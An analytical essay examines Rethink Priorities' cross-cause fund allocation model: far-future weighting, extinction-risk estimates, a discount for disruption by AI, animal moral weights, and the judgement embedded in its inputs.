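The model sorts effects into six periods: 0 to 5 years, 5 to 10, 10 to 20, 20 to 100, 100 to 500, and beyond 500. For the catastrophe funds, nearly all the value lies in the last period, which the donor in the first example gives a weight of 0.1. That weight would have to fall to about 2 × 10^-28 for biosecurity's far-future benefits to score no higher than GiveWell. Nobody could have grounds for choosing 10^-30 over 10^-20, so in practice the weight is either zero or large enough to settle the comparison.

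The figure of 10^32 life-years also assumes a huge future. Newberry's estimate of 10^30 expected lives comes to 10^32 life-years if each person lives for a century. Even if the biosecurity fund reduced extinction risk by one percentage point, the future would have to be a hundred times larger than Newberry's estimate for the fund to save 10^32 life-years in expectation.

In reply to a reader, Rethink Priorities confirmed that giving any meaningful weight to the period beyond 500 years makes these funds' scores very large, though not necessarily positive. A highly risk-averse donor who gives that period a weight of just 1% might avoid some catastrophe funds because they could permanently harm the future.

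The other safeguard is to include worldviews that give the far future no weight. At launch, five of the 14 worldviews gave no weight to anything more than a century away, and together they had 30% of the credence. They resemble Duffy's earlier comparison, which counted only the next few generations. If each worldview determines only how its own share of the money is spent, this 30% stays the same however many people would live in the galaxy under the other worldviews.

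When a donor splits the budget by credence, the exact size of the future hardly matters. If every far-future benefit and harm in the last row of the table were a million times larger, the allocation would still be 45% to biosecurity and nuclear policy, 15% to health and 40% to animals. The donor's credence in worldviews that count the far future determines those worldviews' share of the money, and the model's estimates of benefit and harm determine which catastrophe funds receive it.

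The estimates also assume a time of perils. Duffy acknowledged in the same discussion that risk might stay constant or rise and fall repeatedly, and said she would like to include these possibilities. They greatly affect the value of survival. With a constant 20% risk per century and today's population, the expected future would be about 4 × 10^12 life-years, so no fund could save anything like 10^32. But averaging over the possibilities would change little, because biosecurity would still score about 10^29 even if the time of perils had only a 1% chance of being true.

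Grilo asked why the model includes effects 500 years away but leaves out the effects of farm reforms on soil animals, which are also very uncertain. Duffy replied that researchers have frameworks for modelling extinction risk and broadly agree that extinction would be bad, whereas nobody knows whether the reforms help or harm soil animals overall. The reply is a good reason to think that preventing extinction has large effects, but a weaker reason to think that a particular AI project prevents it, since the project's overall effect may be as uncertain as a farm reform's effect on soil animals.

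### If AI disrupts everything else

The launch model cut the scores of every fund outside AI by 40%, because advanced AI could kill the people other charities help or make those charities' work unnecessary. One reader thought a 46% share for animal welfare was still too much, given the progress of AI. Marcus Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, replied that raising the cut to 90% would give AI little more money. It would also reduce the total for catastrophic risks, since the cut applies to biosecurity and nuclear policy too.

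Davis attributed this to how attitudes to risk, diminishing returns, cost-effectiveness and the aggregation methods interact. For example, making other work less effective doesn't make a cautious donor more willing to fund work with a small chance of a large payoff. The walkthrough figures show how this can happen. For the donor who distrusts the best outcomes, a 90% cut in effectiveness lowers GiveWell's score from about 20,000 to 2,000, but the AI fund's score is still negative. For the donor who maximises expected value, a 40% cut leaves biosecurity about six times as good as AI, and the two are equal only at a cut of about 90%.

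Davis called the 40% an approximation, based on his own judgement and the answers he got from informally asking several people who work on cause prioritisation or AI, including some at AI companies. He would like to replace it with a formal survey, and to distinguish between a project becoming less effective and becoming less likely to work at all. But he suggests that a better estimate might not change the allocation of money much. A donor can be convinced that AI will transform the world within ten years and still doubt that the available AI projects will make the outcome better.

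### Changes since the launch

The model has changed a lot, so results from one version may not hold in the next. The table compares the launch version with the methodology Rethink Priorities had published by November 2026.

| Input | Launch, May 2026 | Methodology, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation methods | Nine | Six |
| Later effects | One discount for each period | Separate factors for washing out and cluelessness in each period |
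| Disruption by AI | A discount on funds outside AI | A multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 |
| Animals | One moral weight for each kind | The probability that the animal matters, and its weight if it does |

Separating washing out from cluelessness makes it clearer why a worldview gives the far future no weight, but it does little to limit the largest scores. A factor of one in 1,000 for washing out would reduce 10^31 to 10^28, which is still far above any health fund's possible score. The far future stops affecting the result only if the factor is zero or very close to it.

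The change to the animal inputs matters for donors who dislike risk. A chicken might have a 50% chance of suffering as much as a human and otherwise feel nothing. Helping it has the same expected benefit as helping a chicken that certainly suffers half as much as a human, but it may achieve nothing. The new version can value these cases differently under a risk-averse worldview.

At launch, Rethink Priorities also promised a detailed sensitivity analysis to show how much each input changes the result, but it was still preparing this in November 2026. In *Frequently asked questions*, the organisation says that beliefs about animals, risk and cluelessness affect the result at least as much as the funds' cost-effectiveness does. Until it publishes the analysis, donors can't easily check that claim or see which of these beliefs affects the AI share most.

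### Judgement in the inputs

A donor's credences have to come from outside the model, and with some methods they almost entirely determine the allocation. In the last worked example, animal welfare gets 40% of the money because animal worldviews have 40% of the credence. One commenter on the launch had far less credence in consequentialism than Rethink Priorities' 60%, and couldn't find their preferred moral theory among the options. Rethink Priorities replied that donors can enter their own views in the tool's advanced mode. That helps people who know their credences, but it doesn't show that the defaults are right.

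The factual inputs also contain a lot of judgement. In a discussion under Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, a post about the first grants, Duffy explained how she estimated the value of cage-free campaigns. She started with an outside evaluator's estimate that The Humane League, a charity that runs these campaigns, helps 2 to 44 hens per dollar. For a second estimate, she took the charity's own figure of 2 and multiplied it by between 6 and 15 to allow for reforms happening sooner than they otherwise would. She then cut this second estimate by 70%, because the next dollar probably achieves less than the average past dollar. She combined the two estimates to get about 10 hens per dollar.

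Duffy called the 70% a rough guess. Grilo pointed out that the evaluator's estimate was also an average of past spending, so it probably needed a discount, though perhaps a smaller one. Applying the same 70% cut to both would roughly halve the final figure. The exchange also led Duffy to correct a typing error in the published range. Although an error of that size is trivial compared with those in the far-future estimates, it could be found because the estimate used a count of hens.

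Nick Laing, another commenter, worried about who makes these judgements. He used an AI system to review the backgrounds of the researchers listed on the organisation's website, and concluded that many had worked on animal welfare or catastrophic risk but none had a special interest in global health. Davis replied that these were not the main contributors, and that the project's leader had started out in global health research. He asked critics to identify specific inputs that seemed biased, since they are all public. He also said that some people in each of the three fields had complained that Rethink Priorities was too friendly to at least one of the others.

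Davis is right that a wrong number is better evidence of bias than a researcher's CV. But many of the most important inputs, such as credences in moral theories, have no correct value to check them against, so Laing's concern is more serious here than it would be for an estimate of how many deaths nets prevent. Rethink Priorities has also received grants from the organisations behind six of the eight funds in the launch model, although it discloses this and says they had no part in choosing the funds. Both Laing and Davis would like other groups to build competing models.

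The model also leaves out the main point of some moral theories. Contractualists, for example, object to adding up small claims, but the model adds them up anyway because it has to give each fund a single score. Rethink Priorities accepts that its versions of non-consequentialist theories are only stand-ins for what those theories would recommend, and that it hasn't yet included virtue ethics. If the model gives such a theory 10% of the credence, the theory's defenders might still disagree with how the model uses that 10%.

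Rethink Priorities says many allocations close to its own are probably just as defensible, but that a fund can't use a range to decide where to send each dollar. In *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, Davis describes the work as incomplete and probably wrong in ways that nobody has yet identified. He argues that people who refuse to build a model still make the same assumptions without stating them. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, and doing so made it possible to notice how close the AI fund's benefits and harms are, but it isn't a reason to trust the final percentages.

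### Checks before following an allocation

A donor can learn most by rerunning the model with no weight on anything beyond 100 years. The case for AI risk work depends on the number of future people if its share of the money disappears, but not if the share stays about the same. The share might also rise, because ignoring the far future removes the largest possible harms from the calculation.

Running each aggregation method separately also helps, because an average can hide a disagreement. For the donor with 20% credence in maximising expected value, splitting by credence gives biosecurity 20% of the money, while expected choiceworthiness gives it 100%. If the donor is equally confident in the two methods, averaging them gives biosecurity 60%, which may be a reasonable compromise, but neither method recommends it.

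When a model gives a fund little or no money, the donor should find out whether the fund is estimated to achieve little or to do harm. More evidence that AI is dangerous would strengthen the case for a fund that reliably reduces the risk by a small amount, but it might not help a fund whose projects could also bring the danger sooner. For the AI fund, the most useful evidence would be about the side effects of the projects it supports.

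The settings can mislead. A user commenting on *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* was baffled by a slider in Donor Compass that asks how much priority AI risk should get. Setting it to 0% only means that the model doesn't reduce the other funds' scores, though it looks like a decision to give AI risk no value. The user also complained that the tool doesn't explain how the answers led to the result.

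Finally, the right allocation depends on how much money there is. The published split assumes a budget of $200 million, but the first round of grants came to just over $700,000, less than half of one $2 million step. In the walkthrough, the donor who maximises expected value gives all of a $10 million budget to biosecurity, but moves 40% of a $100 million budget to nuclear policy. Rethink Priorities treats each gift as part of the larger sum, which makes sense if the rest of the money is coming. If it isn't, returns have hardly begun to diminish, and more of each worldview's share should go to its top-ranked fund.
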